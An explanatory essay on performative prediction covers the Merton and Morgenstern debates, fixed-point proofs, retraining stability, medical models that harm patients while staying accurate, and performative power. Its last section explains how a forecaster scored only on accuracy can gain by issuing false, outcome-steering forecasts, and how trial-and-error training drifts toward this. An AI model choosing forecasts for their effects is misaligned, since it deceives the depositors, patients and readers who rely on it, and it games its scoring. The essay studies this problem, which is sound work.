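# When a forecasting system becomes a controlling one: the roles of compute, latency and authority

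## What separates a forecast from an act of control

A forecast states what will happen, usually as a probability, while control makes something happen. Most institutions give the two jobs to different people. For example, a meteorologist estimates the chance of ice, and a highways manager decides whether to send out the salt lorries. The jobs still overlap, because people and machines act on forecasts, and their actions can change the event that was forecast. Economists and sociologists have argued over this overlap since the 1920s. Computer scientists returned to it in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which means prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts.

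A weather report that gives a 90 per cent chance that tonight's temperature will fall below −5 °C is only a forecast, because the report does not affect the temperature. A thermostat makes no forecast. It measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. Switching on the boiler is an *intervention*, an act that changes a cause and so changes the probability of an outcome. The boiler warms the room, which changes the thermostat's next reading, and that reading determines whether it switches the boiler again. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output becomes part of its input. A *controller* is a device that uses a feedback loop to hold a quantity near a target.

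The third device is a heating system that forecasts tomorrow's cold and fires the boiler tonight. It takes the weather forecast, uses a model of the house to estimate how cold the rooms will be at seven in the morning, compares several starting times for the boiler, and picks the cheapest one that gives 20 °C by breakfast. Because it selects an output for the effect it expects, it is an *agent* in a minimal sense: it would select a different output if its outputs had different effects. Researchers have turned this condition into a formal test. The thermostat fails the test, which shows that a controller need not be an agent. If an electrician wires the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it will keep turning the air conditioner on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The heating system would leave the air conditioner off once somebody entered the new wiring in its model.

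The heating system also forecasts the temperature outdoors and indoors, but the boiler affects only the indoor temperature. Suppose the system predicts 12 °C indoors at seven o'clock and the boiler fires in response. The house reaches 20 °C, and the prediction is false because the system acted on it. Such a forecast is *self-defeating*. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* when issuing it helps bring about what it describes.

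### Seeing a forecast and issuing one

A record of correct forecasts is not enough to tell whether the forecaster foresaw the outcomes or helped cause them. Causal inference distinguishes these possibilities with two probabilities. P(outcome | forecast) is how often the outcome follows when the forecast is made. P(outcome | do(forecast)) is how often it would follow if someone issued the forecast regardless of the evidence. Because the forecast then no longer depends on the evidence, any remaining link between forecast and outcome comes from the effect of issuing it.

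In an invented school of 200 pupils, half are strong and half are weak. A tester predicts that 100 named pupils, 80 of them strong and 20 weak, will make large gains this year. Teachers then give the named pupils more attention. A strong pupil makes a large gain with probability 0.9 if named and 0.7 if not, and a weak pupil with probability 0.3 if named and 0.1 if not. Among the named pupils, 78 per cent make large gains (80 × 0.9 plus 20 × 0.3), against 22 per cent of the others, so the forecast looks very accurate. If the school instead picks the 100 names at random, the list holds about 50 strong and 50 weak pupils, and about 60 per cent of the named pupils make large gains, against 40 per cent of the others. The gap falls from 56 points to 20. The forecast's influence accounts for those 20 points, and the tester's skill in telling the pupils apart accounts for the other 36.

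In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson tested the effect of random predictions on schoolchildren, in an experiment that *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses as its main example. They gave the children of one elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it identified pupils about to "bloom", but they picked the bloomers, about 20 per cent of the children, at random. Eight months later those children had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, treats results like this as a lower bound on the effect of beliefs, because people in experiments often suspect a trick. He adds that press coverage of the first study may have made teachers in later studies more suspicious.

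Mistaking patients' risk under current treatment for their risk if that treatment changes can kill people. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, discusses an algorithm, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death so that doctors could decide whom to admit. A history of asthma lowered the estimate because hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. The estimate was accurate as long as that practice lasted. If doctors had used it to send asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the treatment that made them low-risk.

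That error would at least have shown up in the death records. Zezulka and Genin's other case is a score for the risk of long-term unemployment. If caseworkers withhold the best training from people with high scores, those people stay out of work and the score looks accurate. The two researchers found in Swiss administrative data that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, though they stood to benefit most. Good accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a forecast did not affect the result. Better evidence comes from asking, as Biggs does of any belief that came true, whether the outcome would have changed if the belief had been different and all else the same.

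### From no influence to control

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagines a solvent bank, the Last National Bank, whose depositors rush to withdraw their money after hearing a rumour that it is insolvent. Each withdrawal makes the rumour more credible to those still in the queue, and within two days the bank has failed. In this example, an analyst's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of failure this month could replace the rumour.

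Suppose an analyst estimates the probability that a bank will fail. Her forecast has *no influence* if she writes it in a notebook that nobody opens. It has *influence* if publishing it changes the outcome, for example by leading depositors to withdraw their money, whether or not she intended that. *Steering* begins when she chooses the figure for its effect, as she would if she had bet against the bank's shares and published 60 per cent rather than 30 because only the higher figure would start a run. Steering becomes *control* when it largely settles the outcome before anyone else can change it, as it would if she published at an hour when the bank would run out of cash before the central bank could arrange a loan.

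*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that a published forecast has influence only if a person or system treats it as credible and uses it in surroundings that are sensitive to that use. The credibility need not rest on evidence. It may come from the forecaster's reputation, or from a procedure that requires a forecast when only one is available. Sensitivity can also be deceptive, because a forecast may change the measurement without changing the thing measured. For example, a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may mark the pupil's essay more generously.

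The shift from influence to steering is harder to observe, because a forecaster can choose the same number as an honest estimate or because of a calculation about the run. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the same distinction in machine learning, where a model can achieve low error by learning the world as it stands or by steering the world towards a state in which its errors are smaller. The last step, from steering to control, depends on how much time other people have and whether they are free to do something else.

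A *trigger* stands outside this sequence. It is a rule fixed in advance that starts a set action when a forecast crosses a set value. A cheaper heating system might do little more than fire the boiler at midnight if the forecast low is under −5 °C. This rule can determine the morning's temperature as firmly as a planner could, while everyone in the house is asleep, but it does not compare options or choose between them. The householder controls the heating because shechose the threshold. If she changed it to −10, the house would stay cold on nights with forecast lows between the two values. A forecaster can still steer the heating for its own ends by reporting −6 in order to fire the boiler, and her threshold does not protect her against this.

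Three quantities affect how far along the sequence a forecasting system gets. Compute, the amount of calculation available, limits how many outputs the system can compare by their consequences before it must issue one. Latency, the time from an observation to the action based on it, determines whether anyone can intervene before the action takes effect. Authority, meaning how much a change in the forecast changes the probability of an action, determines how much the outcome changes with the forecast.

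### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought a published forecast of a social event could be right only by luck. In his 1928 thesis, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity and so alter the outcomes it was about. He thought this problem affected prediction throughout the social world, but not the prediction of natural events. In a 1935 article, which *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates in part, he wrote that a person with perfect foresight would need to know how everyone's actions affect prices and how his own future behaviour would affect everyone else.

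In 1948 Merton named the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasted it with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He was interested in the harm such beliefs do, above all white Americans' beliefs about Black workers, whom unions excluded and then condemned as strikebreakers. He discussed the opposite case, a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment, in a footnote and called it the "suicidal prophecy". In 1957 Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect".

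In 1954, between Merton's work and Popper's, two papers showed mathematically that a correct public forecast can exist even though publishing it changes the result. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote one, on prices, and Herbert Simon wrote the other, on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which are unpublished, from public ones. If p is the published forecast and R(p) is the outcome that follows its publication, the forecast is correct, or self-consistent, when p = R(p).

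Simon's argument holds for any election in which voters react smoothly to a poll. Suppose a candidate would win 54 per cent of the vote if no poll were published. Under a bandwagon effect, some voters switch to the apparent leader, and each point above 50 in the published poll adds, say, 0.2 points to the candidate's result. Under an underdog effect, each point above 50 subtracts 0.6 points.

| Share announced | Result with bandwagon effect | Result with underdog effect |
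|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 84 |
| 50 | 54 | 54 |
| 52.5 | 54.5 | **52.5** |
| 54 | 54.8 | 51.6 |
| 55 | **55** | 51 |
| 100 | 64 | 24 |

Publishing the private forecast of 54 makes it wrong in both columns. A pollster who allows for the reaction and publishes 55 in the first case, or 52.5 in the second, will be right. Such a self-consistent forecast must exist if the result varies continuously with the announced share. On a graph with the announced share on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical, it is a point where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The curve cannot start below the diagonal at 0, because no share is less than 0, or end above it at 100, because no share exceeds 100. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. With one variable, this follows from the intermediate value theorem; with several, Brouwer's fixed-point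 theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists.

The proof assumes that the curve is unbroken, and critics attacked that assumption. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. A voter picks one candidate or the other, so the result moves in jumps. The forum essay *Fixed points and free will* gives the usual fix, which is to describe people by the probability of each choice and require only that those probabilities respond continuously to the forecast. Even without this fix, the objection seems weak for a large electorate. If ten million voters change their minds at slightly different values of the forecast, each jump is one ten-millionth of the vote, and some forecast will be right to within that margin.

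The objection that reactions may be discontinuous is serious where many people, or a machine, respond at a single value. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 proofs have survived several attacks on their logic, but that some writers consider continuous reactions unrealistic in social life and conclude that the result rarely applies. A trigger is a simple example of a discontinuous reaction. Suppose a boiler fires whenever the forecast indoor temperature for seven o'clock is below 15 °C, and the house reaches 20 °C if it fires and 12 °C if it does not. Any forecast below 15 °C then leads to 20 °C, and any other forecast leads to 12 °C, so no single number is a correct forecast.

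A system can randomise its forecasts so that they are right on average. Suppose it forecasts slightly under 15 degrees on three nights in eight, each followed by a 20-degree morning, and exactly 15 on the other five, each followed by a 12-degree morning. The average morning temperature is (3 × 20 + 5 × 12) ÷ 8 = 15, so the forecasts are right on average, but each one is wrong by three to five degrees. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, even within many subgroups. This holds however abruptly outcomes react to the forecasts, as long as they stay within fixed bounds. The paper also constructs cases in which such forecasts pass every test of this kind but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

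Proving that a correct public prediction exists is a modest result. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and may never learn it. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) extends the question to a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. Even when such an economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

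More than one forecast can also be correct. This happens most easily when people do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, rather than the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a traffic jam. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1 frightens them off and makes 0.1 correct. Announcing 0.9 brings in money and effort and makes 0.9 correct. An announcement of 0.8 would also be correct, but it is unstable, because if the system announces slightly less, the true chance falls below the announced figure. Requiring only that the forecast be correct does not determine which of the three the system gives, yet the founder's prospects depend on it.

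## How a forecast changes the outcome it describes

A navigation service might forecast a ten-minute drive on a back road after a concert. If enough drivers read the forecast and take that road, it jams and the drive takes half an hour. This can happen even if the service gives an honest estimate and gains nothing from sending drivers there, because drivers prefer the quicker road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) uses a similar case to show that a forecast can change the outcome it describes without any attempt at manipulation.

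Forecasts of an epidemic can go wrong in the same way. *Performative paternalism* (2025) discusses the models that governments used during the Covid-19 pandemic to estimate, for example, how many critical-care beds they would need. A high estimate could lead a government to restrict contact between people, and people might keep their distance more strictly as conditions worsened. Both reactions would reduce the number of beds needed. The estimate would then look too high when compared with the number of beds in use, even if it had helped to reduce that number.

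Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people act on it, so two models with identical arithmetic could have opposite effects. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two kinds of hospital model. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted prompts a follow-up visit, which may prevent the readmission. But doctors may respond to a forecast of death by withdrawing life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

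Forecasts also affect the data used to train later models. A lender sees repayment records only for the applicants it approved, so rejections based on an early model leave gaps in the next model's training data. Patients who learn that a "high-risk" label brings extra care may exaggerate their symptoms, which changes the model's inputs rather than the outcome. Many organisations respond by periodically retraining the model on new data. Whether that works depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast.

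### Correcting a forecast again and again

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, invented a set of companies whose investors and customers react to published profit forecasts. They needed the companies for a training experiment, but the equation behind them also shows what repeated correction does:

actual profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast

Suppose a company would earn a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast, and that once a forecast is published it earns 0.7 times this undisturbed profit plus 0.6 times the forecast. An analyst publishes 6, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. She corrects her forecast to 7.8, and the company earns 8.88. The next two corrections give 9.53 and 9.92. Each correction closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 10.5, where the forecast is self-consistent because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The analyst only reports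 the latest result each time and never tries to raise the company's profit, but the company ends up earning 75 per cent more than it would have without her.

The coefficient on the forecast is what matters here, so the table below changes only that coefficient and keeps the undisturbed profit at 6. A coefficient of 1.2 represents investors who overreact to good news, while −1.2 represents a market in which a high forecast attracts so many competitors that profits fall.

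| Published forecast | Coefficient 0.6 | Coefficient 1.2 | Coefficient −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 7.8 | 11.4 | −3 |
| Third | 8.88 | 17.88 | 7.8 |
| Fourth | 9.53 | 25.66 | −5.16 |
| Fifth | 9.92 | 34.99 | 10.39 |
| Self-consistent forecast | 10.5 | −21 | 1.91 |

In the second column the forecasts keep growing, and in the third they swing ever more widely. A self-consistent forecast exists in both cases, but repeated correction moves away from it. In the second column, that forecast is a loss of 21. If the analyst solved the equation and announced this loss, investors would react so badly that a healthy company would lose exactly 21. No real profit grows forever. At some level investors would stop reacting so strongly, and the forecasts would settle at a point that depends on where that happened.

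### The distribution map and the retraining condition

A machine-learning model usually makes forecasts for many people at once, and it can change their characteristics as well as their outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who named performative prediction, describe this with a *distribution map*. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of characteristics and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under the intervention do(θ). The profit equation is a simple distribution map, in which θ is the forecast itself and D(θ) puts all its probability on one value, 4.2 + 0.6θ.

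The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. To measure the movement, Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, written W. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W is the least work that turns one heap into the other, counting the amount of earth and the distance it travels. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two sets of parameters θ and θ′,

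W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two. When ε is 0 the model has no influence, and the problem is ordinary machine learning. In the table, ε is 0.6 in the first column and 1.2 in the other two, since a distance has no sign.

A model is at a *stable point* if it has the lowest error of all available models on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it gives the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because new data never contradict the model. A team that retrains every month and finds nothing to change might wrongly conclude that its forecasts have no effect, yet at the stable point of 10.5 the published forecast adds 4.5 to the company's profit.

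Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if ε is less than γ/β. Both constants describe the loss, the formula used to score the model's errors during training. The constant γ is the least curvature of the loss, which sets how sharply the error must at least rise as the parameters move away from their best values. The constant β is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters change by one unit. A small shift in the data can change the trained model a lot if β is large, but a large γ limits that change.

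Together the three numbers limit how far one round of retraining can move the model's parameters. If the old parameters had been one unit different, the data would have differed by at most ε, and the new parameters by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, the differences shrink with every round. There is then only one stable point, and after k rounds the distance to it is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. For a single number scored by squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so εβ/γ equals ε and the condition is that ε is below 1. This is why the gap in the first column shrinks to 60 per cent of its previous size each round.

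Above γ/β, retraining may still settle, but this is no longer guaranteed, and in the second and third columns it doesn't. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real records to simulate loan applicants who altered three of their ten recorded characteristics to look safer. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly but kept oscillating when they reacted strongly. The researchers also tried adjusting the model by one small step per round. The model settled at the lower sensitivities they tested, even though none of them met the condition under which they had proved that this method settles.

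The loss must also be curved, because low sensitivity alone is not enough. If the loss is linear in the parameters, the best value always lies at one end of the permitted range. An arbitrarily weak reaction in the data can then flip the model from one end to the other every round.

Triggers cause another kind of failure. The boiler that fires on any forecast below 15 °C has no self-consistent forecast, so a model retrained nightly would alternate between forecasts of 12 °C and 20 °C forever. No finite ε describes this map, because two forecasts on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily close and still lead to morning temperatures 8 °C apart.

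One remedy for oscillation is to keep the old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems, and can do so faster than is possible with the latest data alone. The third column of the table shows why this might help. If the analyst sets each forecast to the average of the last two results, her forecasts after 6 and −3 are 2.4, 4.56, 0.02 and 1.45, approaching 1.91, because overshoots in opposite directions partly cancel. Averaging would not help in the second column, where every result errs in the same direction.

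### Stable forecasts and forecasts with the smallest error

A stable model has the smallest error on the data that results from its own use, but another model might have a smaller error on the data that would result from using that other model. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest error after its own influence *performatively optimal*, and they use a biased coin to show that it need not be stable. The same calculation works for a hypothetical exam. Half the pupils are strong and pass with probability 0.7 without a forecast, and the other half are weak and pass with probability 0.3. For every ten points a forecast is above or below 50 per cent, the pupil's true chance of passing moves one point in the same direction.

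If a model initially forecasts a 70 per cent chance of passing for strong pupils, 72 per cent of them pass. Retraining raises the forecast to 72 per cent and then to 72.2, where it settles and exactly matches the pass rate. The optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error, forecasts 75 per cent for strong pupils and 25 for weak ones. These forecasts are wrong by 2.5 points, since 72.5 per cent of the strong pupils and 27.5 per cent of the weak ones pass. Yet the model's average squared error is 0.2000, against 0.2006 for the stable model, because its exaggerated forecasts widen the gap between the two groups' pass rates, which makes the results slightly easier to predict.

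When a forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the stable model and the optimal model are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a curved loss, the distance between any stable point and any optimum is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. Finding the optimum is much harder than finding a stable point. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a team can check whether a model is stable using only data gathered while that model is in use. To check whether it is optimal, the team would have to know how people would react to every other model it might have used. Ordinary retraining does not supply that knowledge, so a forecaster can find the optimum only by experimenting or by modelling people's reactions. Whether it looks for the optimum depends on how its makers reward it.

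### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

People usually check a model in use by comparing its forecasts with what happened. The unemployment scores described earlier gave a reason to distrust that check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which a medical model can pass this check while making patients worse off.

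They measured accuracy as *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients correctly. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. For a survival forecast, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

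Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients likely to live longest. Its model uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model gives those patients lower chances of survival, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from patients who would have benefited and gives it to patients who gain nothing from it.

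In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When the hospital treats everyone, the AUC is 0.60. When it uses the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71. The AUC rises because the difference in survival between the groups has grown, which makes a patient's group a better predictor of survival.

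The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a deliberately simple setting:

- Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.
- The model divides patients by one yes-or-no characteristic, and doctors treat only the group whose forecast is above a threshold.
- The mix of patients stays the same after the model arrives.

In that setting, if doctors reserve treatment for the patients with better prospects and treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone and treatment helped the patients they now exclude, using the model has also harmed those patients. Neither result depends on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a good score in a validation study does not rule out this harm. In simulations restricted to treatments that help on average, the researchers still found harmful models, some of which gained more than 0.1 in AUC. They used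 no patient data, so they have shown that harm without a fall in AUC can arise from ordinary treatment effects, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

A second check, *calibration*, is whether about 40 per cent of the patients who received a forecast of 40 per cent survived. The model in the invented hospital would fail this check, because only 20 per cent of the patients with fast tumours now survive. But a beneficial model would fail it too. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nobody's outcome, which is a sign that it was useless for choosing treatments. Either the hospital still treats each group as it did before, or it changed the treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

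A model's accuracy can also fall because its forecasts help people avoid the outcome. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. Doctors then use the model to treat the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall to 15. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model whose use had prevented 15 heart attacks. Similarly, school districts that forecast which pupils will fail to graduate, and spend money on helping them, want that help to make the forecasts wrong.

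In the simple setting, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether the model did harm or good, provided one knows whom the doctors treated before and whether the forecast outcome is a good one. The researchers suggest using this to check for harm after the fact. For new models, they recommend a trial that gives a randomly selected group of doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses instead on predictive performance.

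In the most extreme case, acting on a forecast makes it impossible to observe the outcome that would have tested it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct even if the patient would have recovered. A wrong prediction then harms the patient, and doctors lose the chance to discover the error.

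The loss can also continue after the conditions that justified a forecast have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies venovenous ECMO, a form of artificial lung support, to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. Patients who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, and their survival may then worsen because they no longer receive the treatment. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records will not show it, because none of these patients will have received it.

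### Measuring influence and learning under it

Sensitivity describes how strongly people react to each unit of change in a model. The total change a forecaster can cause also depends on how far it can alter the model. If the sensitivity, ε, is 0.6 and a platform can move its parameters by at most 5 units, the distribution can shift by at most 3. Outsiders seldom know either number. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring the result directly. It defines *performative power* as the ability of a firm that runs an algorithmic system, such as a content recommender, to cause change in the system's participants.

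Hardt and colleagues' method uses places where a small difference in a score produces a large difference in what users see. Suppose a video service estimates a viewer's interest in two videos at 0.801 and 0.799, and shows the first at the top of the page and the second below. If 30 per cent of viewers watch the first and 18 per cent the second, the position must explain nearly all of the 12-point difference, because the forecasts were almost equal. Hardt and colleagues treat such effects as lower bounds on performative power, since the firm may have stronger ways to influence users than the one observed. They suggest the method for competition cases, where lawyers often disagree about what the market is, because it requires little knowledge of the market, its products or its prices.

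In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the greatest performative power. The ability to tailor content to each person increases this power. Competitors and other outside options reduce it, because a service has less influence over viewers who can easily leave. The measure describes how much a firm could steer its viewers, so a high value does not show that the firm is doing so.

Having a lot of influence over people also makes it harder for a forecaster to learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the usual case in which a team trains a model on a sample and then applies it to everyone. A routing company might test a new model on users in San Francisco before releasing it across the whole Bay Area. The San Francisco drivers react to the forecasts during the test, and the other drivers react after the release,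 perhaps differently. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the forecasts come true, so the model looks accurate until the wider population reacts in ways that make its forecasts wrong.

The researchers prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample. The limits depend on the size of the sample and on the share of people in it who changed their behaviour because of the forecasts. If 300 of 1,000 test drivers took another route, that share is 0.3, and the company can use it to estimate the share across the Bay Area.

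Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the result with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017, more than 60 million rows before processing. In their example, job centres forecast who is at risk of long-term unemployment and give those people places on training courses. The more people the centres assign to training, the higher the guaranteed limit on the error in what the model has learned about the population, although the actual error may be much smaller. The limit rises because each successful placement leaves a record of what happened to that person after the forecast, instead of what would have happened without it. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also found that retraining on a sample the forecasts have already altered can lower the limit, so a team need not discard such data.

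### Slow reactions and outside causes

The basic framework covers strategic behaviour when people react only to the model currently in use, as the loan applicants did when they altered their records. The distribution map gives the same distribution every time a team uses the same model, regardless of what came before. But people's reactions can also depend on past forecasts. A town that evacuated last year for a flood that never came may ignore an identical warning this year.

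Slow reactions cause a less obvious error. Suppose the overreacting investors still have a coefficient of 1.2, but profit moves only halfway to its new level each quarter. An economist compares two identical companies whose forecasts differ by 1. After one quarter their profits differ by 0.6, so she wrongly concludes that the coefficient is 0.6 and that repeated forecast updates will settle. If the company starts at 6 and the analyst updates her forecast every quarter, profit goes to 8.7, then 11.67, then 14.94, and continues to climb. The economist measured only half of the effect because the rest arrives in later quarters.

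Later researchers extended the framework to allow for this. In the *stateful* version, which Rodemann and colleagues use, the next distribution depends on both the model and the present distribution. This version can represent habits, lost trust and gradual adjustment. However, whoever runs the model then has to learn how people react from each starting point, and a single deployment shows their reaction from only one.

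The basic map also attributes every change in the data to the model, although real populations change for other reasons too. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital whose patients are growing older, which alters its data whether or not it uses a model. If the hospital introduces a risk model during this shift, a rise in deaths could come from the patients' age, from treatments doctors withheld because of the model, or from both.

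## When a forecaster chooses answers for their effects

A model that influences people can lower its error by describing them more accurately or by making them easier to describe. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, similarly distinguishes perception, which changes a creature's beliefs to fit the world, from action, which changes the world to fit the creature's goal (Levine, *Math for AI Safety*, 2026). A creature whose only goal was to make its predictions come true would do best in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has the same incentive to favor a predictable world, provided its answers can help produce one.

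### Two ways to lower the same error

Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative risk* for a model's average loss on the data that its own use produces. In the notation of the distribution map, it is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss and z is one person's record. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the model's answers and the data. The slope of PR(θ), which shows how a small change in θ would change the loss, therefore has two parts:

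slope of PR = (effect of changing the answers while the data stay fixed) + (effect of changing the data while the answers stay fixed)

The first is the *learning part*, which fits the model to the world, and the second is the *steering part*, which makes the world more like the model.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a certain bank will fail this year. Some readers react by withdrawing their money, so the true probability is q = 0.2 + 0.4p. The newspaper grades its forecaster by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. The expected loss is

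q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right-hand side measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is one half. The second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, q. If the forecast had no influence, the forecaster could not change q and would do best by announcing p = q. A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a forecast against what happened. It is *proper* if honesty earns the best expected score when the forecast has no influence. Squared error is proper, but the newspaper's forecast does have influence, so honesty may not earn the best expected score.

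The only self-consistent forecast is 1/3. Its expected loss is 0.222, all of it from the unpredictability of the event. Announcing 0 lowers the true probability to 0.2. The forecast is then wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but the loss from unpredictability falls to 0.16, so the total is 0.20. The newspaper would get its best score by telling readers that the bank cannot fail, when the bank has one chance in five of failing.

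The next table splits the slope at four possible forecasts. A positive slope means that a slightly lower forecast would have a lower loss.

| Forecast | True probability | Expected loss | Learning part | Steering part | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.208 | −0.16 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 | +0.133 | +0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.250 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

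A training procedure that follows only the learning part stops at 1/3. One that follows the total slope continues down to 0.

This false forecast happens to help the bank. For a weaker bank, with q = 0.4 + 0.4p, the self-consistent forecast is 2/3, but the best-scoring one is 1. Announcing that the bank is certain to fail raises its true chance of failure to 0.8, again for a loss of 0.20. Squared error doesn't measure what happens to the depositors, and it favours whichever false forecast pushes the probability of failure further from one half.

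### Which kinds of training steer

Repeated retraining follows only the learning part, because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed. If the newspaper starts at 0.2, its next forecasts are 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, approaching 1/3. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that several other procedures also lead to self-consistent forecasts or close to them, including gradient descent, which is the small-step version of retraining, and a prediction market in which each trader has little weight. These procedures all hold the outcome's probability fixed while choosing the forecast.

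Trial and error with live forecasts follows both parts. Suppose the developers publish a forecast of 0.30 for some banks and 0.36 for other, identical banks, and keep the version with the lower average loss. The expected losses are 0.218 and 0.226, so they keep 0.30, although 0.36 is closer to the probability that results from publishing it. Further rounds with lower values would bring the forecast to 0 without anyone deciding to mislead the readers.

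The difference between the two versions is hard to detect because luck makes individual scores vary far more than 0.008. The developers would need about 3,300 forecasts of each kind before the expected difference was twice its standard error. A video service that predicts what each viewer will watch could collect that many in a day, while an economist who issues one forecast a quarter would need more than 1,600 years.

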